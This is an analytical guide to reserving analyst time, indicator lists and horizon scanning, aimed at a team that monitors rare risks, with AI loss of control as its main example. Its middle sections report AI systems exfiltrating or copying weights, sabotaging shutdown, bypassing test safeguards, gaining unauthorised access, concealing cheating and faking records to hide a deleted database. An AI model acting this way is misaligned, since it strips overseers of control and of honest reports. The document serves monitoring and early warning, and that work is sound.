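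A simple queue gives an idea of the cost. Treat the team as one very fast worker who handles routine tasks in the order they arrive. The tasks come at random times and vary in length, with an average of eight analyst-hours. In this model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is

average task length ÷ (weekly hours available − weekly hours of routine work),

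measured in weeks. The table converts this to working days.

| Routine work per week | No reserve | 20 hours reserved | 40 hours reserved | 60 hours reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 0.20 days | 0.22 days | 0.25 days | 0.29 days |
| 320 hours | 0.50 days | 0.67 days | 1.0 days | 2.0 days |
| 350 hours | 0.80 days | 1.3 days | 4.0 days | Backlog grows without limit |

Reserving the same 40 hours increases average turnaround time by 25 per cent in a lightly loaded team, doubles it in a team with 320 hours of routine work, and multiplies it by five in a team with 350. The reserve is a tenth of capacity in all three rows, but it takes up a fifth of the slack in the first, half in the second and four fifths in the third. A team therefore needs to know how busy it already is to judge how much a rule such as "ten per cent for unlikely scenarios" would slow its work.

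The model exaggerates the slowdown because, in it, ten analysts can all work on the same eight-hour task. In practice, each task takes one person a full day, with or without a reserve. If ten analysts work on separate tasks and we remove one analyst, average turnaround at 320 hours rises from 1.2 to 1.65 days, an increase of 37 per cent, though the wait before anyone starts a task more than triples. At 350 hours, turnaround still more than triples, from about 1.5 to 4.6 days. A manager can therefore keep a reserve in a team with slack, but should cut some routine work first in a team without it. Otherwise reports will be late, and the manager will soon face pressure to take the hours back.

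### Ways to make a reserve cheaper

The team can lend reserve hours to routine work when no tail scenario needs them, as long as it can recall them immediately. For example, an analyst with no signal to check on Wednesday can help with the weekly report and stop if a signal arrives on Thursday. Suppose 20 of the 40 reserve hours can be lent, and on average half of those go to routine work. With 320 hours of routine work, average turnaround in the single-queue model then rises by about 60 per cent instead of 100. The actual benefit is somewhat smaller because the lent hours won't always be available when the queue is longest.

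Lending out reserved hours is also the most likely way to lose the reserve. The borrower has a deadline and the lender usually doesn't, and March and Simon expected routine work to drive out everything else under those conditions. Whoever recalls the hours should therefore not be responsible for the weekly report, and shouldn't have to give reasons. Analysts should borrow hours only for tasks they can stop partway through. The team should record how many hours it lends and how long each recall takes. If nobody has recalled an hour in six months, the team can hold a drill to check whether recall still works.

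Reserve work can rotate among analysts so that it doesn't depend on one person, who would lose touch with new models, get the blame for every false alarm, and could leave with everything the team knows about its unlikely scenarios. But if the job passes to a new person each week, nobody remembers what the forum looked like a month ago, so small changes are hard to see. Terms of about three months, with a week of overlap, seem a reasonable compromise, although no study cited here has tested a particular length.

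A ceiling on the reserve protects routine work when a frightening signal appears and everyone may want to investigate it. In the table, with 320 hours of routine work, reserving 60 hours multiplies turnaround by four, and at 80 the backlog never clears. This suggests a ceiling of 60, which would let the reserve grow by half in a bad week. If the team wants to exceed it, a senior person should deliberately choose which routine tasks to drop.

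Telephone engineers solved a similar problem with trunk reservation, a rule that a network accepts an ordinary call only if doing so leaves a set number of lines free for priority calls. An exchange might have ten lines, ordinary traffic that would keep eight of them busy on average, and rare urgent calls that would occupy a tenth of a line on average. If callers who can't get through give up, about 13 per cent of urgent calls fail without reservation. Keeping the last free line for urgent calls reduces that to about 0.2 per cent, while failures among ordinary calls rise from 13 to 18 per cent. The equivalent rule for the team is that nobody starts a new routine task if that would leave no analyst free. This doesn't delay routine work in a slow week, because the rule applies only when just one analyst is free. It protects time for unexpected signals, but doesn't make anybody look at a scenario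 that has produced no signal.

Airlines have to decide how many seats to keep for business travellers who book late and pay more. Ken Littlewood of the airline BOAC published a rule for this in 1972. The airline should keep reserving seats for late bookers until the chance that they will need one more falls to the low fare divided by the high fare. In the earlier example, an hour of routine monitoring prevented £400 of fraud and an hour on a suspicious forum post was worth £1,250, a ratio of 0.32. By the same rule, the team should reserve just enough hours to cover the demand from new signals in about two weeks out of three. If an hour of routine work prevents £2,000 of fraud, the ratio exceeds one and the team should reserve no hours.

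Littlewood's rule is useful because it bases the size of a reserve on how often the team would fill it. This requires a record of past demand, which a team can gather within a few months for first checks of new signals. No such record exists for standing looks, because an unwatched scenario generates no requests for attention. The rule also relies on the £1,250 figure, so all the doubts about that figure apply to the rule's result.

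### The James Webb telescope's reserve

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which operates the James Webb Space Telescope, has kept a reserve of observing time for years despite heavy routine demand. The director may hold back up to 10 per cent of the telescope's observing time, according to STScI's *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time*. Astronomers compete for ordinary time in annual cycles. For Cycle 5, which began in July 2026, they requested 99,782 hours, about 12 for each hour available, according to STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*. STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity* gives a ratio of 18 to 1 for a more recent call.

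Scientists can apply for discretionary time on any day of the year. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* describes two kinds of request. Time-critical requests, typically for less than 15 hours, are for observations that the applicant couldn't have proposed in the last round and that can't wait for the next. Discovery requests, typically for less than 10 hours, follow up a new finding that could greatly speed up research. In 2025, astronomers used the reserve to measure the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had briefly seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth.

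Rules about what the reserve can't be used for protect it as much as its size does. Applicants can't resubmit a rejected proposal unless something substantial has changed, so the reserve doesn't become a second chance after the ordinary competition. They also can't use it to prepare for a later round or to hold time for objects that nobody has discovered yet. STScI's staff first check whether a request is urgent and reject it without outside review if it isn't. Up to four outside scientists then grade the rest. Review takes at least five days and typically about three weeks, and even the fastest observations start two or three days after approval. A monitoring team would often have to move faster, but it can likewise check eligibility quickly before anyone spends time on the merits.

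STScI's rules for director's discretionary time have moved away from speculative observations. When STScI (2024) introduced discovery requests, it allowed small pilot observations that would have an extraordinary impact if they succeeded. STScI's *JWST Cycle 4 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* records that the institute later withdrew this permission with immediate effect. According to Reid's (2026) *30 Years of Strategic Director’s Discretionary Time (DDT) Programs*, NASA's policy still lets the director support high-risk programmes. But a pilot observation is the closest thing in astronomy to checking a stream that has shown no evidence yet, and a test of urgency works against it because an applicant can show urgency only by pointing to something that has already happened.

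Large planned programmes have drawn heavily on the reserve. In the telescope's first cycle, the director gave 530 discretionary hours to 13 programmes that would quickly show other astronomers what the instruments could do. In April 2023, STScI convened a working group on exoplanets, planets around other stars. *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) recounts that STScI asked the group to consult astronomers about priorities and develop a concept for a discretionary programme of about 500 hours. STScI had therefore chosen the field and the approximate number of hours before the group settled on a subject.

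The *Report of the Working Group on Strategic Exoplanet Initiatives* (2024) recommended a survey of rocky planets around small, cool stars to find out which have atmospheres. The director accepted, and STScI expected the observations to run from 2024 until early 2027. STScI staff manage the programme, outside scientists advise on the targets, and ordinary programmes generally keep priority for specific observations. If the largest possible reserve, a tenth of each year's observing, comes to about 800 hours a year, the programme uses roughly a quarter of it over two and a half years.

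Exoplanet research had already won about a third of observing time in the telescope's first few cycles, so it was hardly neglected. The defence of giving it discretionary time is that some valuable projects are too large for the ordinary competition, and the Hubble Deep Field is a good precedent. The director of the older Hubble telescope used discretionary time to observe an apparently empty patch of sky, and the image showed thousands of galaxies. But planned projects have leaders, timetables and committees to argue for them, and nobody can argue for a surprise before it happens. By December 2025 there was another working group on discretionary time, this one for long-term monitoring, according to the agenda in STScI's *The 19th Meeting of the JWST Users Committee (JSTUC)*. A monitoring team that allows planned projects to draw on its reserve should limit them to a stated part of it.

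The telescope's managers also reduced the ordinary time they offered for Cycle 6 to up to 7,700 hours, down from 8,000, partly so that fewer programmes would run past the end of the cycle, according to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*. An analysis team can likewise promise fewer routine reports than it could deliver in a perfect week.

### Dividing the team's 40 hours

Our team of ten could split its 40 reserved hours in half. It could spend 20 hours reviewing the five scenarios, four hours on each, every week, whether or not anything has happened. It could spend the other 20 on first checks of new signals. If software cuts the week's 2,000 items to 50, the analysts can spend 24 minutes on each.

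No formula shows that an equal split is best. The team keeps two accounts because a new signal always seems more urgent than a scenario that has been quiet for a year. In a single account, first checks would gradually take the hours meant for standing looks, much as urgent requests displaced pilot observations at the telescope. The team can lend out hours reserved for first checks, because demand for them varies and the team will notice when a signal arrives. It should not lend out the hours for standing looks, though an analyst can move a look from Tuesday to Thursday. After six months, the team can use its records and Littlewood's rule to resize the account for first checks. If four hours turns out to be too little for a useful look, it should shorten the list of scenarios.

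With 320 hours of routine work and 40 in reserve, the team has 40 hours of slack, half of what an active analysis takes. The reserve is therefore enough to find a signal and establish that it deserves serious study, but not to carry out the study. That would require taking analysts off routine work, and the team should decide in advance who can authorize it. If routine work grows to 350 hours, keeping 40 hours in reserve would multiply turnaround time by five. The team could then halve both accounts and look at each scenario once a fortnight, which would limit the increase in turnaround time to about two thirds.

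## Watching a list of indicators with steps agreed in advance

An indicator list lets a monitoring team and its managers agree in advance what to do about each event on it. Without one, somebody has to argue for taking two analysts off routine work to study a worrying signal, probably while the weekly report is late and the signal is still ambiguous. If the managers agree in January to reassign two analysts when a listed event occurs, nobody has to make that case if the event occurs in August.

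Watching also takes little time once the list exists. Checking five indicators for each of five scenarios, at five minutes per indicator, takes about two hours a week, a tenth of the time the team reserves for open-ended looks at the same scenarios. And an analyst who raises a false alarm over a listed event has followed an agreed procedure, so colleagues have less reason to blame the analyst for the wasted week.

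This assumes a team can do most of the hard thinking beforehand. Intelligence services have been trying to do so since the late 1940s.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence officers call this method indications and warning. Around 1948, US agencies began listing the actions the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on such warnings for the US government for three decades, wrote the standard account as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), the shortened public edition, starts from the idea that a country preparing for war will or may take certain steps, and that analysts can work out many of them in advance. An attacker must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and order the attack. Each expected step is called an indicator, and evidence that someone is taking it is called an indication.

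The people who compile these lists break general steps into specific ones so that those gathering information know what to look for. A list might have a dozen entries for calling up soldiers instead of one. Compilers draw on logic, history, the military doctrine of the country being watched, and what that country did in its last real crisis. Grabo thought that theory could not replace having watched a real crisis, and AI monitors had little evidence from real incidents before those of 2026.

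Even a large mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and collectors observe only some of those, so a team that waits for most of its indicators to appear will wait too long. Analysts used to sort indicators into early and late, but gave this up because the time between preparation and action varied so much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since May, whereas the preparations to suppress the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took a few days.

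Watching indicators can show that an attack has become more likely, but it can't predict the date. The intelligence scholar Wirtz thinks this is why the method went out of fashion, since policymakers and the public came to expect predictions of who would do what, where and when. The agreed steps should therefore be worth taking even if no attack follows.

Grabo wrote that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning." Field collectors kept the list in the safe with their other instructions, and the analysts who had helped write it seldom needed to consult it. She suspected that its greatest use was in forcing its compilers to examine in detail what an adversary would have to do.

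She put more trust in a chronology, in which an analyst enters every report that might matter, including rumours, under the date of the event. Reports arrive late and out of order, and events that seemed unrelated sometimes turn out to have begun in the same week. But a chronology takes so much work that few analysts keep one. Watching a list takes little work until indications start to arrive, and then it takes a lot.

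### Working backwards from a self-copying AI system

In the team's self-copying scenario, a copy of the system is running on a stranger's machine in June. For that to happen, the system must have obtained its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), sent them somewhere, found chips powerful enough to run them, and paid for those chips or broken into them. To last, it must also have replaced any copies that the machines' owners deleted.

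The team then looks for something observable at each step and for the innocent event that would look the same. In training slides on choosing indicators, the consultancy Proactive Worldwide (2019) scores each indicator from 1 to 5 on diagnosticity, observability and timeliness. Diagnosticity is how well an indicator separates the scenario from innocent explanations, observability is how easily an outsider could learn of the event, and timeliness, as used here, is how much warning the indicator leaves. The scores below are invented for the example.

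| Indicator | Likeliest innocent explanation | Diagnosticity | Observability | Timeliness | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model tries to copy its weights in a published test | The instructions encouraged it | 2 | 5 | 5 | Analyst who grades new models |
| A developer finds an unexplained transfer of a file as large as its model | Human thieves, or a backup set up wrongly | 3 | 1 | 4 | Analyst with contacts at the developers |
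| Somebody uses stolen cloud accounts to run a language model | Ordinary criminals | 2 | 2 | 3 | Analyst with contacts at cloud companies |
| Two unconnected owners find the same unknown model on their machines | Human hackers | 4 | 3 | 2 | Analyst who reads security forums |
| Deleted copies reappear elsewhere within hours, altered to avoid detection | Very skilled human hackers | 4 | 3 | 1 | Analyst who reads security forums |

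How strongly an indicator supports a scenario depends on how often it would occur anyway. Suppose somebody would run a model on stolen accounts in 80 per cent of months if a system were copying itself, and in 40 per cent of months if none were. Seeing this happen in a given month would double the odds that a system is copying itself. If it happened in 2 per cent of months without self-copying, seeing it would multiply those odds by 40.

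A team is better off keeping the three scores separate, because adding them would rank the published test first, with 12 points out of 15, although it is among the weakest evidence in the table. The team can use observability and timeliness to decide how much effort to put into watching for an event, and diagnosticity to decide how much to do when it occurs. If a model attempts copying in a published test, an analyst might spend half an hour checking what the testers had told the model to do. After an unexplained transfer, an analyst might call the developer the same day. If two unconnected owners find the same unknown model, two analysts leave routine work at once. The transfer belongs on the list even though an outsider would rarely hear of it. Grabo advised against removing an indicator just because collectors probably wouldn't detect it, since they might learn of it by luck.

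### Seven indicators of loss of control

The most developed public list for AI is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It draws its indicators mainly from four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, so the list is based on expert judgement and hasn't been tested on past cases the way wars tested Grabo's lists.

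Four of the seven indicators concern how a system treats the people in charge of it. Scheming means covertly pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to comply. Deception means systematically creating false beliefs. Manipulation covers both exploiting vulnerable people and coordinating with other AI systems to get round controls. Self-preservation means avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. In one experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

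The list also includes unauthorised resource acquisition, such as getting into restricted networks, and drift, the gradual loss of good behaviour while a system is in use. The remaining indicator is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal that happens to produce the right results in training. For example, a game-playing program seemed to have learned to collect a coin, but it had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

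Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine these indicators into a scale modelled on public warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in production, meaning systems in real use |
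| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
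| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system that has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with cascading effects across connected systems |

They decline to say which level the world had reached when they published in February 2026, because they say this was outside their research. Later events make it possible to try out the criteria.

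### Applying the levels to 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations studied the incident and found that the agents had bypassed the test's safeguards, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and concealed attempts to cheat, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that wasn't designed for communication between agents.

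An analyst could place this incident almost anywhere on the scale. It began in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, although "controlled" is a poor description because the evaluation's subjects attacked another company. It clearly involved at least two indicators in one context, which is enough for Level 3. The presence of three indicators (concealment, coordination against controls and unauthorised access) points to Level 4, as does the undermining of safeguards. The activity also reached one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An analyst who wanted to declare an emergency could call that a cascading effect across connected systems and choose Level 5.

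Much of this uncertainty comes from the punctuation. If any item in the Level 4 row is enough, the summer's attack easily qualifies. If the four items before "and/or" must all be present, the attack doesn't meet that condition, because production incidents weren't widespread, but it may still qualify through the last item.

The looser reading gives an awkward result for a case in the Institute's own report. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this behaviour as deception, self-preservation and scheming, so the case involves three indicators, along with concealment and measurable harm. Yet they also describe it as isolated and quickly contained, which seems to fit Level 2.

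The indicators overlap, which is part of the problem. Hiding a mistake can count as deception because it misleads people, as self-preservation because it avoids correction, and as scheming because it is covert. An analyst who counts labels will see three pieces of evidence where there is only one. Counting separate acts would be safer. The Hugging Face incident would still reach at least Level 3, because breaking into a network and concealing an attempt to cheat are different acts. Anthropic also found that its own models had broken into real organisations during tests. If a test that escapes onto the open internet counts as production, this finding supports the same level, because a similar pattern has then appeared at two developers.

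For a monitoring team, the exact level matters less than how the team responds when it changes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want the levels to set thresholds for a stronger response, but they leave the response to later publications. A team that adopted the scale would have to write its own steps, name the person who declares a level, and decide whether "and/or" in the scale means that any one condition is enough or that all must be met.

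### Developers' thresholds and the EU's alerts

AI developers' safety frameworks set out steps to take when certain conditions are met. Most of the conditions are capabilities, which a developer can test for before anything goes wrong. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability was "Critical". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

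A developer can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. This reverses the burden of proof, so uncertainty leads to more caution instead of delay. The weakness of such thresholds is that the company runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules. An outside team may also learn that a model has crossed a threshold only when the company announces it.

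The difference between inside and outside observers is greatest for the automation of AI research, where systems would improve their successors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat this as a form of drift and suggest watching for unrecorded changes to a model, signs of retraining and unexpected shifts in its parameters. These checks would reveal a system that modifies itself secretly, but would miss a company that openly uses its models for research, because the company would authorise and record every change.

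OpenAI's 2025 framework measured results instead. One sign of Critical capability was a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, sustained for several months. This sign would also detect authorised automation, but only after months of faster progress, and only the company can measure that progress directly. Outsiders see release dates, which also depend on marketing and safety reviews. A monitoring team would learn more by regularly asking companies what share of their research AI does and how often people reject its work.

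The EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. To send an alert, the panel needs to suspect either that a model poses a concrete risk or that it meets the legal conditions for being classed as a systemic risk, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 90* page.

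Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), any member of the scientific panel may start preparing an alert without being asked, but issuing it takes a simple majority of the members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, though the regulation doesn't require any particular action. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start when it gets an answer.

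It also does little to help members find time for the work. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who spends a week drafting an alert on a hunch is apparently not paid for it. Requested work is therefore likely to crowd out alerts, much as routine monitoring crowds out tail scenarios.

Published reports up to December 2026 mention no qualified alert. One could exist unpublished, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that after the summer's incidents, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether the breaches had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The AI Office doesn't need an alert to send such requests.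 It issued its first ones on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The panel can therefore be active without issuing an alert, but the alert procedure remains untested, and nobody yet knows whether 31 experts would agree on a warning while the evidence was still weak.

### Unlisted routes, harmless indications and late warnings

A list covers only the routes its compilers imagined. Grabo observed that every crisis brings actions nobody had listed, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that "unknown unknowns" dominate the risk of losing control of AI. The self-copying example has such a gap. Its first two indicators assume that the system starts on its developer's computers and must take its weights with it, but a small model whose weights anyone can download has no need to do so. At an industry summit in October 2026,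 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited an Anthropic report suggesting that small models might be only months away from spreading between devices like computer worms, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

The usual reply is to revise the list on fixed dates and after every serious incident. American and allied agencies did this after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, which had taught them a good deal about how the Soviet army mobilised. If two analysts each spend a day on revision every quarter, it takes the team little more than an hour a week. Analysts can add the worm once somebody has written about worms, but only a wider search might turn up something nobody has thought of.

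Indicators that several scenarios share give some further protection. A self-copying system, a criminal gang running a stolen model and a company hiding a training run all need computers. Unexplained use of AI chips is therefore worth watching for all three, and it would probably also accompany some scenarios that aren't on the list. Because a shared indicator doesn't show which scenario has begun, the agreed step should be to find out, and any drastic measure should wait for more specific evidence.

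Many indications also turn out to be harmless. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven of their indicators have already occurred in some form, but acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. They count insecure code as an indication, citing a study in which about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files contained security flaws, which they interpret as goal misgeneralisation. But models learn from public code, much of which has the same flaws, so the finding would be expected whether or not a loss of control was approaching. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, told the October summit that the summer's break-ins were "early warning shots" from systems that weren't yet very powerful, and said they "aren't that major".

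If a list requires weeks of work every time a chatbot misleads someone, managers will soon stop following it. The team can prevent this by recording how often each indicator appears and scaling back the agreed step for any that has become common. Deception in a laboratory test, for example, might have warranted a week's study when it was new but only a one-line record now. However, a behaviour can also become common because the risk is growing, so the team should keep counting the events it no longer investigates individually and treat a sharp rise in their number as a separate indicator.

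The objection about timing is harder to answer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. Measurable harm is one of the criteria for Level 4, so some damage may already have been done when that level is declared. The EU's procedure would also be too slow for an attack that lasts two days, because it requires a majority vote and a two-week assessment before any measure is taken.

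A team can gain time by attaching small steps to early indicators instead of saving its whole response for a high alert level. Calling a developer about an unexplained transfer takes ten minutes and does no harm if the cause was a faulty backup. For the fastest dangers, the agreed step must be one that software or a duty officer can take at once, such as suspending a cloud account. Someone with authority over the accounts must accept in advance that some suspended customers will be innocent.

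## Searching widely for signals that no scenario predicted

Horizon scanning is the systematic search of many sources for early signs of developments that a team is not yet considering. It can help the team notice dangers missing from its lists of scenarios and indicators.

Conservation scientists took up scanning after failing to anticipate the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the possible costs, which became apparent only much later. They think conservationists could have foreseen the issue if they had been looking.

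A wider search would have added little before the Fukushima tsunami or the collapse of Lehman Brothers, because both were known possibilities. Nobody can count the dangers that no scenario covers, so it is hard to say how much time to spend searching for them.

### Ansoff's weak signals

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Igor Ansoff (1975), a founder of strategic management, made the case for businesses to search widely. Most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems, although Ansoff noted that observers had blamed a lack of such systems for the surprises that had overtaken numerous firms since the early 1950s. The forecasts of the time mainly extended past trends, so they were little use when a trend broke.

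A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a possible change that fits no established trend. Ansoff measured a signal's strength by how much the manager knows about the change. Mankelwicz and Kitahara set out his five levels of knowledge in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals* and count the lowest two as weak. The table applies the levels to an invented case in which freelancers complain online about clients who pay promptly but never take a phone call.

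| Level | What the team knows | In the example | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something may be a threat | Several freelancers find these clients strange | Read more complaints |
| 2 | Where the change comes from | The clients are AI agents with payment accounts | Find out whom to call at the hiring websites |
| 3 | Roughly what harm it could do, and when | Agents could soon rent premises in other people's names | Draft a plan with the websites |
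| 4 | What anyone could do about it | The websites could check clients' identities | Recommend the checks |
| 5 | How the responses would turn out | Checks at the three largest sites would stop most of it | Carry out the plan |

The last column follows Ansoff's idea of a graduated response. A firm can become more aware and more flexible long before it knows enough to take direct action, so it needn't choose between ignoring a vague threat and committing heavily to a response. Mankelwicz and Kitahara read Ansoff as mainly faulting managers for searching too little and too late, and only secondarily for missing signals. *Preparation Not Prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, puts readiness to detect and respond to change ahead of predicting the future.

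Holopainen and Toivonen argue in *Weak signals* that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. One difficulty is that a signal's strength on Ansoff's scale depends on who observes it. The silent clients may puzzle a monitoring team but already be familiar to a hiring website's fraud department, in which case one phone call would take the team from level 1 to level 3.

### Scanning with and without a set issue

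Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish issue-centred scanning from exploratory scanning. Issue-centred scanning looks for further signals that would confirm or refute an already identified issue, and watching indicators is a strict form of it. Exploratory scanning looks for the first signals of issues nobody has identified.

Our ten-analyst team's software cuts 2,000 weekly items to 50 by comparing them with what the team is looking for, so it tends to discard items that fit no scenario. Exploratory scanning therefore needs to include discarded items. An analyst could spend an hour a week reading 20 of them, chosen at random. If a new kind of event produced 50 discarded posts over ten weeks, the analyst would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise that it mattered.

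Keyword searches have a similar weakness, because choosing the words requires some idea of what to look for. An Australian system for detecting animal and plant diseases, which Wintle and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by searching for broad words such as "dead" as well as the names of particular diseases. An AI team might similarly search for phrases such as "nobody told it to".

Bengston (2013), in *Horizon Scanning for Environmental Foresight*, warns that a narrow scope leaves an organisation open to outside surprises, while a broad one can overwhelm it with unimportant signals. Forest planners who looked only at trees would have missed the rise of the car, which transformed the use of American public land in the twentieth century. But when the US Forest Service tried scanning for "natural resources and the environment", it found the topic too broad and narrowed it to forests.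 Bengston suggests combining a broad scan with deeper searches in selected areas.

Asking people may work better than reading more. Hiltunen (2007), in *Where Do Future-Oriented People Find Weak Signals?*, surveyed 121 futurists and others who work on the future. They rated scientists and researchers as the best source, followed by futurists, colleagues, academic journals and the reports of research institutes. The sample wasn't random, and the futurists in it had a reason to rate futurists highly. The survey also didn't test whether the sources people valued gave the earliest warnings. Even so, a monthly call to a few researchers takes little time, and they may mention something odd that they would never publish.

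### The procedure used in conservation science

Each year, about 25 conservation experts from around the world spend several months looking through papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each sends a facilitator two to five short written cases for issues that seem novel, plausible and potentially important to conservation worldwide. The facilitator circulates the resulting 50 to 125 cases without their authors' names. The experts score them anonymously, and the facilitator keeps roughly the top 30.

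Each expert then investigates about five cases that other people wrote, usually outside the expert's own field. Wintle and colleagues explain that non-specialists have fewer preconceptions, and that the specialists will contribute their knowledge anyway. The group meets to discuss every case on the shortlist, including whether the issue is new or just a restatement of an old one. Everyone then scores the cases again privately, and the group publishes the top 15.

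Anonymity gives a junior researcher's case the same chance as a famous professor's, and private rescoring lets people change their minds without telling anyone. But the procedure doesn't ensure novelty by itself. Wintle and colleagues find that participants drift towards important but well-known issues. One remedy is to ask all participants whether they have heard of each issue, then exclude the familiar ones.

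The organisers rank issues by their median score instead of the mean, to reduce bias. If eight experts give an issue 3 out of 10 and a ninth gives it 10, the mean rises to 3.8 but the median stays at 3. Using the median prevents one enthusiast from pushing a pet issue up the list, but it also prevents one expert who knows something the others don't from doing so. A team looking for tail scenarios could allow each member to keep one case a year on the list regardless of its score.

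The selection criteria also need to change for that purpose. Sutherland and Ockendon balance novelty against a realistic chance that the issue will occur, so an issue with a 1 per cent chance would probably score badly however much harm it could do. A monitoring team should instead ask whether each step from the signal to the harm is possible, and score the size of the harm separately.

Sutherland and Ockendon put the scan's total annual budget at £9,000, which can hardly cover the time of 25 experts. If each expert gave five days, the scan would take about 1,000 hours, as much as our team spends in a year on first checks of new signals. A team of ten can't copy the whole procedure, but its members can write half-page cases, score them privately, discuss them and score them again.

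### Clustering signals in Singapore

*Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes how staff and interns at the Centre for Strategic Futures, a foresight unit in Singapore's government, began meeting for an hour every Monday this year to discuss signals. They collect these from newsletters, social media, events, outside contacts and conversations with other officials. They make collecting as easy as they can and leave judging what the signals mean to the meeting.

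In many of these meetings, staff group signals that may point to the same larger change. For example, one cluster about gambling spreading into other parts of life included a betting company's pop-up bar and the popularity of games that sell random prizes. Other clusters combine signals that seem unrelated, such as Americans attacking food delivery robots and people in China starting to book fitness trainers who come to the door. Staff thought both might reflect a change in the services people want brought to their homes.

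The centre uses individual signals in existing research and starts new projects from clusters. It also uses clusters to alert other government teams, and works with outside colleagues to rank them. A cluster is easier to pass on than a single odd story because it comes with a checkable claim about what is changing.

Clustering can reveal a change too faint to see in any one source, but it can also produce patterns by chance. Fifty signals make 1,225 possible pairs, and a team that kept 50 a week for a year would have nearly 3.4 million pairs. Some will look meaningful even if nothing connects them, and the robots and fitness trainers may be such a pair. A team can guard against this by asking what else would be true if the cluster were real, then sending someone to check. If AI agents were hiring freelancers, for example, some of the websites' newest clients should be placing orders around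 the clock. If the team can't think of anything to check, the cluster isn't ready to become a research project.

### What reviews of scans have found

The organisers of the first global conservation scan checked its 15 issues about ten years later. *Ten Years On* reports that five issues appeared to have become widely prominent and had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to study the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. In their own summary, Sutherland and Ockendon are more positive, saying that almost all the issues had become more important.

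Five out of 15 is respectable for a list of issues that few people were discussing. According to Wintle and colleagues, 77 per cent of the conservation organisations surveyed in 2010 had not heard of microplastics. But 15 issues is a small sample, so the true success rate of such scans could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. The organisers also assessed their own scan, by counting scientific and news articles and having experts score how each issue had developed.

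The review also didn't compare the published issues with the many more cases that the experts had rejected. If a third of those had also become important, the scoring would have added nothing. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that no one counted the important issues that the scan had missed. For tail scenarios, this second omission is more serious, because a team can tolerate ten issues that come to nothing more easily than one catastrophe it never considered.

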